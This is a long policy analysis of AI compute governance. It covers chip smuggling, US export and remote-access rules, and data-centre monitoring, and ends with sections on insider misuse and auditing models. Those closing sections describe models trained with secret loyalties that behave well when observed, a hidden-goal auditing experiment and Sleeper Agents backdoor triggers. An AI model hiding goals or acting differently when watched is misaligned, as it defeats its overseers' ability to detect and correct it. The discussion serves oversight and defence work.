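Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best-known suspected smuggler. According to the joint statement of the Justice and Commerce departments, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of companies it won't sell to. The same month, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told senators that Nvidia had stopped selling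 to Megaspeed because the company had blocked some inspections of shipments.

The government took until November 2026 to put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which stops suppliers from sending them American technology without a licence. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the order cites a "significant risk" of diversion without alleging that any has occurred. Prosecutors have not announced charges against Megaspeed, and the company denies wrongdoing. One of the other six is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which says it never diverted restricted chips.

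News reports early that November described a personal relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, who had by then left Megaspeed, and claimed that US intelligence suspected her of working for China. Jensen Huang acknowledged that he had the relationship and had not reported it to Nvidia's board. The espionage claim remains an allegation. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, and the Chinese government calls the claim unfounded.

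Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after the White House intervened. In his written testimony of 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and had never given Alice Huang confidential information. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman (2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*) that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Some members of Congress don't believe Huang's account, and Nvidia's own inquiry continues.

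Whatever investigators find about Megaspeed, the dates show a weakness in monitoring. Commerce had suspicions in 2024, and Nvidia acted on its own in June 2025, but Nvidia's list did not bind other suppliers, which faced no Entity List restriction for another seventeen months. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated warnings. A register of sales would have helped investigators find the chips faster, but the government would still have had to decide to act.

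### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, is meant to catch this kind of diversion sooner. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, and chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a draft that allows inspections, statements by companies or location signals. Statements are much weaker evidence than location signals, because a smuggler can sign a false statement in a minute but would need a stolen key or special equipment to fake a signal.

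The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final version of the annual defence bill, and Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Eastland. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, as they have done every year for more than half a century, and the president had to sign it.

Nvidia's public position changed that autumn. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, had called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff had told him in private, but never in writing, that they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer, smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its tracking software, Fleet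 Intelligence.

Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, probably around 1% of the world's stock or less. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery but specified no penalties for refusing them. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the software. They might worry about what else an American company could see or do inside their data centres. Opponents of the bill fear that this will drive buyers to Huawei, though so far Huawei has mostly lacked spare chips to sell them.

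### How soon China can replace American chips

Estimates of Chinese production vary because nobody outside the factories knows the yields. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, made an estimate from Huawei's published plans and generous assumptions about production. He estimated that Huawei would make more chips each year, but that they would provide 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

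How soon China's chip industry could catch up with Nvidia depends heavily on growth rates. If Chinese output started at 5% of Nvidia's and tripled each year, while Nvidia's grew 2.5-fold a year in line with world sales, catching up would take about 16 years. If Chinese output grew fivefold each year, it would take a little over four. Transformer mentions reported efforts to triple Chinese AI chip production in 2026, but one or two years of such growth would still leave China far behind.

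Lithography makes fivefold growth hard to sustain. Chinese factories lack ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which costs more and tends to lower yields. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

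Software is another obstacle. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, mostly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target of 2027. Other large Chinese companies still rely on CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. If V5 turns out well, they will have a tested alternative.

### China's use of gallium and rare earths

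China can also retaliate with the minerals it controls. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The ban did not stop chip production, because buyers had stocks and some Chinese gallium still reached America through other countries, much as Nvidia's chips reach China.

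China's restrictions on rare earths worked better. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries had to pause production. In July the US government allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, a chip with reduced performance, to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as part of a trade deal that also covered magnets. That October China announced much wider restrictions, which would have applied to foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. China suspended them after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met, and the US suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

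China therefore used rare earths to win a concession on chips, at least by Lutnick's account. This worked because carmakers ran out of magnets within weeks, whereas Chinese AI developers who lose access to new chips can keep using their old ones. China's position will weaken if other countries build refineries, which should be easier than building an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Until then, an American government that wants to tighten chip controls has to consider the harm to car factories if China restricts rare earths in response.

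### Slowing a rival or helping it catch up

The best evidence that export controls slow China is that people take large risks to smuggle chips past them. They would have no reason to if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful as the restricted ones. Even a temporary delay is a large setback for China while the world's computing power is growing so fast. If AI soon does much of AI research, having fewer chips during those years could leave China at a disadvantage long afterwards.

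The opposing argument is that the controls have given Huawei customers, which subsidies could not. Before 2022, Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to struggle with a domestic alternative. Now they have to use one, and each large customer brings Huawei revenue and helps it find faults. For this reason, Huang argues that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad. Chinese developers may also have learned to train models more efficiently because chips were scarce. Singh reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, seemed to bring open-weight models much closer to the best American ones.

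But China began subsidising its chip industry long before the controls, and in 2025 its government discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington had allowed the sale, so offering more American chips would not have ended the search for substitutes. Kimi K3 is weak evidence that China can manage without Nvidia. A former OpenAI researcher claims that Moonshot and three other Chinese developers trained their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. He may be wrong, but Chinese companies do rent restricted chips abroad on a large scale, a practice the Commerce Department's November rule aims to limit.

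The controls have probably slowed China so far and strengthened its chip industry for the 2030s. This tradeoff looks worst when a government blocks finished chips but allows the sale of chipmaking machines, because Chinese companies then have both a reason to make their own chips and the equipment to do it. ASML still expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. The delay matters a great deal if the next five years will decide who controls AI, but a strong Chinese supplier may be the more important result if the contest lasts decades.

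### What chip records reveal at home

Export controls focus a government's monitoring on chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would cover chips that leave the United States, although most of the world's AI compute is inside the country. American officials could therefore know more about a data centre in Johor than about one in Texas. The coups described in Forethought's research would most likely start with a leading developer or the government of the country where it operates, and export records would contain almost nothing about either.

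A domestic registry could fill part of that gap. It would show whether one company was buying chips much faster than its competitors, or whether a ministry was building a large cluster without telling the legislature. It wouldn't show what the chips were used for or whose instructions the models on them followed, and a government could leave out its military purchases. Purchase records also wouldn't reveal a plan to misuse chips that a company already owned.

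The record keepers also have their own interests. Nvidia knows more about where its chips go than anyone else, and the US government regulates Nvidia. Vice President JD Vance phoned Nvidia's board to urge it to bring Huang back, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), while the Justice Department was demanding documents from the company about smuggling. Huang also told senators about a $25 million donation toward a White House ballroom. This doesn't prove that anyone received a favour, and the same administration blacklisted Megaspeed on the day Huang returned. But if Nvidia and the White House both wanted to hide a domestic buyer, a registry that only they could read would not expose it.

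## Monitoring data centres and rented computing power

A government can leave its own chip purchases out of a registry, but it would struggle to hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Finding out who uses the chips inside is harder. Since November 2026, the United States has expected exporters of AI chips to ask the companies that rent out the chips who uses them.

### How to find a data centre

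A company planning a large data centre has to buy land, apply for building permits and ask the local utility for power, often years ahead. Many of these documents are public in the United States, although the applicant may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Backup generators and gas turbines usually need air-pollution permits, and these permits list the equipment's capacity. Satellite images then show when workers clear the site, put up the buildings and connect the substation.

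Cooling equipment is one of the best clues to how much computing a data centre does. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a building with more chips needs more cooling. An analyst can count and measure the fans on the chillers, which stand on the roof or beside the building, and look up how much heat that type of chiller can remove. The result is closer to a maximum than to actual use, because operators install spare units. A substation's capacity also gives a maximum, since its owner may have built it for later expansion.

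Comparing these sources can reveal things a company hasn't declared. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis. The owner, then called xAI, had applied for a permit for 15. Thermal images showed that most of the 35 were giving off heat.

These methods work best for big new sites in countries with public records. An analyst could easily miss a few thousand chips in a converted warehouse. A government could hide the buildings by putting them underground, but it would still need power lines and a way to release the heat.

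### From megawatts to chips

One of the sites that Epoch AI tracks is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, designed to draw about 1.2 gigawatts across eight buildings. To turn that into a number of chips, first divide by the overhead for cooling and power conversion, then by the power each chip needs, including its share of the memory, processors and network equipment around it:

chips = site power ÷ overhead ÷ power per chip

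Abilene uses Nvidia's GB200 systems, which pack 72 chips into a rack that draws about 130 kilowatts. Including network and storage equipment, each chip needs roughly 2.1 kilowatts. If the site needs 1.3 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, it can power about 440,000 chips. The low and high columns below allow for plausible errors in each number.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
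| Site power (megawatts) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Overhead | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Power per chip (kilowatts) | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Chips | 310,000 | 440,000 | 640,000 |

The true number is probably well inside this range, because it would reach either end only if all three errors were in the same direction. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Oracle planned to buy about 400,000 chips for the site, which is consistent with this range.

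An analyst who didn't know the type of chip would make a bigger mistake. The same electricity could run about 630,000 of the older H100s, but they would provide over a third less computing power than 440,000 of the newer chips. Analysts therefore need to combine power figures with evidence about chip deliveries, or at least the date the building opened.

### Who uses the machines

Crusoe built the Abilene campus, Oracle runs the servers and OpenAI uses them. Satellite pictures of the campus would look the same if Oracle had rented it to someone else.

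Know-your-customer checks, which come from banking, are the usual way to fill this gap. A cloud provider finds out who a customer is, who owns it, who pays the bills and what it wants the chips for, and checks again when something changes. The provider can verify a company registration or a payment, but mostly has to take the stated purpose on trust. In January 2024 the US government proposed to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The reporting duty rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later.

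A provider can use its billing records to estimate how much computation a customer has used, without questioning the customer. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. The total is then about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or between 1.9 and 3.9 × 10²⁵ if the true rate is anywhere from 25% to 50%. Any total in that range would exceed the European Union's threshold for the most powerful models if the customer used it all on one model rather than on hundreds of small experiments.

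Network traffic helps to show whether a data centre is training a model or serving users. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, and at intervals they save a copy of the model's weights. When a model is answering users' questions, the chips work in smaller groups and the load rises and falls with users' daily activity. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could keep records of these patterns and use them to verify what customers report, without reading the customers' data. The patterns have since become harder to tell apart, because developers now train models partly by having them generate and grade huge numbers of answers, which produces traffic much like that from serving users.

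None of these records would show whether a model was learning to write advertisements or to find flaws in military software. The records also depend on the provider and the customer being different companies. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own large data centres and use them for their own models, so no outside provider can question them.

### The American rule on remote access

In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. Most companies took this to cover only purchases, and Chinese developers began renting chips in neighbouring countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

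*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. It is an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but the public can still comment on it until mid-January. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or a group of over twenty countries under American arms embargoes. The group includes China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary in Singapore counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. The limit is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), added up over all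 the chips to which those companies have access. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. With cooling, either group of chips would draw only about 1 to 1.5 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of what Abilene was designed for. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A satellite analyst has almost no chance of noticing a customer at the new limit, so BIS has to rely on what data centres know about their customers.

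The rule defines access broadly. It covers renting to a company from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. It also counts the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which can be far apart so long as they operate as one pool, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of chips in Texas without triggering this rule, though other American laws might stop it. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

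### Knowing the customer's customer

A chip seller usually deals with the owner of a data centre, not the people who rent from it. BIS now expects the seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt. The data centre therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, because suppliers may otherwise refuse to sell to it.

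The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre begins renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in importing the chips. Sellers must warn buyers of this in writing. Data centres that were already renting above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

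BIS exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products or videos, if the supplier reports the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it made. The system must not generate text, images, software or any other new content. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exemption contradicts the explanation published with the rule, which says that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days. The exemption is also hard to enforce because the same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. A provider would have to watch traffic patterns or trust the customer.

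BIS decides licence applications case by case, and it can notify individual companies by letter that they need a licence for particular shipments. This discretion may help it respond to new ways of evading export controls. The same discretion would also let an administration favour one data-centre company over another, and outsiders would find this hard to detect because licence applications are generally confidential.

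### Five countries and the chip designers

Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but the rule's summary lists only the first five. BIS says it may add other countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions.

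Companies with an American headquarters or parent can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter reports every month. According to another National Law Review article (2026), the exporter has to list the parties, their ultimate parents, any further users, and the product, quantity, TPP and date. This favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local competitors in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur, which have to wait for a licence. A measure meant to limit Chinese access may therefore concentrate the cloud market in these countries and put more of it under American jurisdiction.

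The rule also closes another route, in which a Chinese company designs its own chip and has a foreign factory make it, as Sophgo did with TSMC. Factories and packaging companies already have to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed two ways of showing otherwise when the designer or its parent is in one of the five countries or in several other groups of restricted countries. These designers now generally need to be "approved" or "authorized". Another provision requires a licence to send restricted chips anywhere in the world if their designer has neither status.

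Holland & Knight point out that Israeli chip designers, among others, can't qualify as "authorized", so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. These conditions give BIS influence over who may design an advanced chip, well before anyone builds a data centre with it.

### Whether BIS has the authority

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was a service, not an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud services, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress hasn't passed the bill, but BIS has issued an interim final rule on remote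 access anyway.

BIS can argue that it still regulates hardware. Export law has long let it control what people do with American goods abroad, and it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is fairly convincing for chips that have not yet left the factory, but less so for a data centre that imported its chips legally and now wants to rent them to a different customer. WilmerHale also observe that BIS tells existing data centres to obtain a licence within 90 days without identifying which prohibition the licence would lift.

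In its most disputed claim, BIS now says that its 2023 wording always covered a data centre whose main user, with more than half of the computing power, was a Chinese company. It encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such statements "contestable", and data centre operators that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to object. They may find it hard to get a ruling, because Congress has exempted export controls from the law that companies normally use to challenge regulations in court.

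The government may be divided over the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually announce that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale take this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue this one. If the bureau didn't want the rule, it might enforce it less strictly.

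### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same document formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 and never enforced. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, exempted 18 close allies, and limited how much computing power many other countries could import. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a further exemption for small orders, up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer each year. That ceiling was more than twice the new limit, though it applied to purchases rather than rentals.

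The repealed rule dealt with how the world's computing power was distributed. A cloud company with a general authorisation would have had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The new rule doesn't limit how many chips a country or company may accumulate, as long as restricted companies aren't renting them. BIS has also dropped the only American export control on the weights of advanced models. It still claims authority to regulate foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, which gives it leverage over factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

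### Other countries' thresholds

Malaysia is taking a different approach. Its trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each figure makes the other easier to check. A data centre that had installed 10,000 H100s would need almost 20 megawatts to run them at full load. If it used only five megawatts, inspectors could ask whether the chips were idle or had left the country. They could not tell from either figure who was renting the chips.

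European and American state laws measure something else again, which is how many operations a developer used to train one model.

| Law | What it measures | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule | Capacity available to restricted companies | 12,000,000 TPP | The supplier or data centre needs a licence |
| EU AI Act | Operations used to train a model | 10²⁵ | The developer notifies the European Commission and has to assess and reduce serious risks |
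| California's SB 53 | Operations used to train a model | 10²⁶ | The developer publishes safety information, with stricter duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Operations used to train a model | 10²⁶ | Similar duties to California's |

The two kinds of threshold can be compared because capacity multiplied by time gives operations. Twelve million TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that rate, a company would need about 13 months to train a model at the EU threshold and more than ten years to train one at California's. The BIS limit is therefore low enough that a single allowance is of little use for training the largest models.

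The training thresholds rely on developers to report honestly. If a developer rents its chips, a regulator in Brussels could check its report against the cloud provider's bills, provided the regulator had the power to demand them.

### Ways around the rules

A customer could evade the limit by renting less than that amount from each of several unconnected providers. Ten providers could together supply about 7,500 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over a year. If the customer used all the chips in one training run, BIS could argue that the data centres were now linked. But each provider would see only its own share, so someone would have to compare all ten customer lists to notice. Anyone with the power to compare them would also get a detailed view of the customers' business.

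Splitting a training run across data centres used to be impractical, because chips in different places have to exchange too much data. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each update is 200 gigabytes. Sending one over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds, which is too slow if the chips need to send one every ten seconds. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each group of chips train alone for about 500 steps before combining results. With ten-second steps, the groups would exchange an update every 83 minutes and spend about 3% of their time waiting.

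In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. It showed that distance is no longer a fundamental obstacle, though keeping thousands of chips with different owners working together for a year would be much harder. Large companies already train across several of their own sites using fast private links, as Google did with Gemini in 2023, so measuring each building separately would understate the computing power they can use for a single model.

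Shell companies are a more common problem. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in his luggage, carrying 4.8 petabytes of training data between them. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there and used a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent to avoid attention. This customer would have passed a name check. Tracing its owners and payments might have exposed it, but monitoring internet traffic would not have detected the data's arrival.

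The new rule would probably have stopped some earlier deals that were made openly. In November 2025 the same newspaper traced 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Indonesia, where the telecoms company Indosat rented them to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. At 2,592,000 TPP a rack, the total was about 83 million, seven times the limit. The deal appeared legal at the time. It would now need one licence because of the country and another because of the customer, and under BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule it may have been illegal all along. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, which permits limited chip sales to China, requires even the buyers there to screen for unauthorised remote users.

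Better algorithms are a more lasting problem for monitoring, because a developer can benefit from them without breaking any rule. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a developer can match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing. A fixed computing threshold would then miss some models as capable as those it once covered.

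DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a chip made for the Chinese market that computes about as fast as an H100 but has slower connections to other chips. On 758 H800s, the same run would last 153 days. A Chinese company could therefore have trained one of the best open-weight models of its time within the limit BIS has now set. This estimate excludes the failed experiments that come before a successful run, which may use more computing power than the run itself.

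A regulator could lower its compute threshold every year, but it would soon be checking universities and small companies. Thresholds still help regulators find the developers with the most resources, who will usually use better algorithms to build stronger systems too, but they are a poor way to stop everyone else from gaining a particular capability.

### A public record of who has the computing power

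The new rule gives the American government another panopticon effect by letting it gather information about foreign data centres. Like the export records, the rule does not cover domestic data centres.

A public record of each leading developer's share of computing power would have to count chips by who uses them rather than by who owns them, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Developers could report their totals each quarter, and auditors could check them against cloud bills, power use and chip deliveries. Publishing totals by company, without the location of each site, would reveal less to thieves and foreign militaries.

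Such a record would be most useful for showing trends. If a developer with 10% of the world's AI compute quadrupled its capacity every year while the total grew 2.6-fold, its share would reach 15% after one year and 24% after two. Legislators and competitors would have time to respond before the gap became very wide. A company that suddenly rented far more computing power than its sales could explain would also stand out.

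The record would miss secret government clusters. It would also miss a lead that came from better algorithms, since two developers with equal shares of computing power could have very different models. And it would show little about how a company divides its chips between customers and itself. A developer could stop serving half its customers and use the freed chips for its own unreleased model without changing its share of the world's computing power.

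## Monitoring who can use the most capable models

Records of computing power can show that a developer has half a million chips, but not that the chips are running a model unknown to the public. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described three such models at Anthropic. The earliest had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. Such estimates come from informal polls and are probably too high, but nobody outside the company could buy the same help.

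Model weights are a chokepoint only while few copies exist. A developer that holds all the copies can decide who uses the model and cut off any user. That control is fragile because the weights fit in a small file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from those servers at ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, which gives someone a chance to notice.

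Protecting a model from theft doesn't stop the people who already control it from misusing it. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat because they may have, or demand, permissions that nobody else gets. An executive can tell an engineer to run the model for him on the company's own chips. An executive might also first think of seizing power when an unrestricted model's output suggests that this would serve his goals.

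### What an overseer would check

| Question | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights? | Access lists, records of file transfers | An administrator can add a name later |
| Who can run versions without safeguards? | Access lists, records of requests | Staff can remove safeguards by retraining |
| How much compute do internal projects get? | Chip-hours for each project | A project's name may hide its purpose |
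| Can executives alter the logs? | Copies held outside the company | Some activity never enters a log |
| Do outsiders learn of a model before release? | Notices to regulators or evaluators | The developer may decide what counts as a new model |

The access list is only useful if the overseer knows where all the copies of the model's weights are. *Security*, a presentation published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that staff at some developers still keep weights on their own laptops.

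Versions of a model without safeguards answer requests that the public version refuses. Developers have good reasons to make them, because a tester who meets a refusal learns little about what the model could do. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI had given it a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for this purpose. Forethought suggests allowing access to such versions only through an interface that records every request, or only after several people approve. A developer could also make them for one test at a time and delete them afterwards. Retraining is harder to police, because researchers constantly adjust models in their ordinary work and any adjustment might remove the safeguards.

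An overseer can check a developer's figures for internal compute by testing whether the reported uses add up to the total. Suppose a developer runs 500,000 chips for a 30-day month, which makes 360 million chip-hours. If it attributes 200 million to customers and 130 million to named research projects, 30 million are unaccounted for. That equals about 42,000 chips working all month, and is more than ten times the chip-hours DeepSeek used for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. Idle chips and repairs might explain the difference, but the overseer would know how many chip-hours the developer still had to account for.

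Logs need protection from the company's own leaders. One method is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every fingerprint after it. An executive who controlled the whole system could recalculate them all, so someone outside the company must regularly receive the latest fingerprint. This reveals tampering without showing the outsider the log's contents.

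Outsiders have few rights to hear about a model before release. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to give state officials summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. A developer can therefore obey the law and still not tell the public about a model until months after it starts using the model internally.

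### Safeguards against insiders and thieves

Forethought recommends that developers start by writing rules for what their models may do. Models should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around the developer's security or plant a secret loyalty in a model. Government contracts should contain similar limits, and no single official should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

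To enforce the rules, developers would train models to refuse forbidden requests. They would also review records of use over longer periods, because preparations for a coup can look like ordinary lobbying in any one session. One team would write the description of how a model should behave, a second would turn it into training data, and a third would run the training. At least two people would review all the code. A team of testers would try to obtain an unrestricted model or plant a loyalty in one, under conditions as realistic as possible.

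A powerful chief executive could abolish most of these safeguards. Forethought accepts this but thinks they would still help. A government can't rewrite its contract with a developer on its own, and an executive will find it harder to justify scrapping a measure that barely slows anyone's work. The safeguards could also deter people who would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. This last argument is the most convincing, though it doesn't apply to someone who plans ahead.

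*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines the standard scale for protection against theft. Each of its five security levels is a judgement about which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
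| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the best such agencies | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

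Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a company whose chief executive co-wrote the work it summarises, lists 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. The top level of security, Security Level 5, remains an aspiration. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* published a first set of requirements for it in 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it.

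The insiders SL3 is meant to stop are employees who abuse their access. A chief executive who can rewrite the access rules is a different problem, and higher security levels may make it worse. This is because one of the best defences against theft is to let fewer people near the weights, which also leaves fewer people who might notice misuse. Requiring several people to approve access helps with both problems, unless the executive can fire all of them.

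Better security could also prolong a leading developer's advantage. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that training methods, unlike weights, can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such leaks help hostile states, but they also help competitors catch up. A government that pushed one developer to SL5 and stopped the leaks would want to watch that developer more closely.

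### Audits for secret loyalties

Ordinary tests are designed to detect bad behaviour, but auditors checking for a secret loyalty also have to consider that someone may have trained the model to behave well whenever it is observed.

Auditors can start by asking the model to review an illegal order that benefits the company's chief executive, then repeat the request with a stranger's name and compare the answers. They can also examine the model's internal activity, search the training data for examples that favour a particular person, and read the training code and the record of who changed it. Forethought wants independent auditors to have all of this material, because planting a loyalty that survives testing may require specialised code that a reader would notice.

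An experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) supports the request. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Forethought notes that the teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only exchange messages with the model failed. The result is encouraging, but the researchers planted the goal to learn about auditing. A developer who wanted to hide a model's secret loyalty could first try it against every known test.

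Behavioural testing alone is unlikely to reveal a rare hidden loyalty. If the loyalty shows up in one conversation out of 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The true odds may be worse, because whoever planted the loyalty can tie it to a situation that auditors are unlikely to create. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that behaviour can be tied to a trigger in this way in simple cases. The models it tested wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

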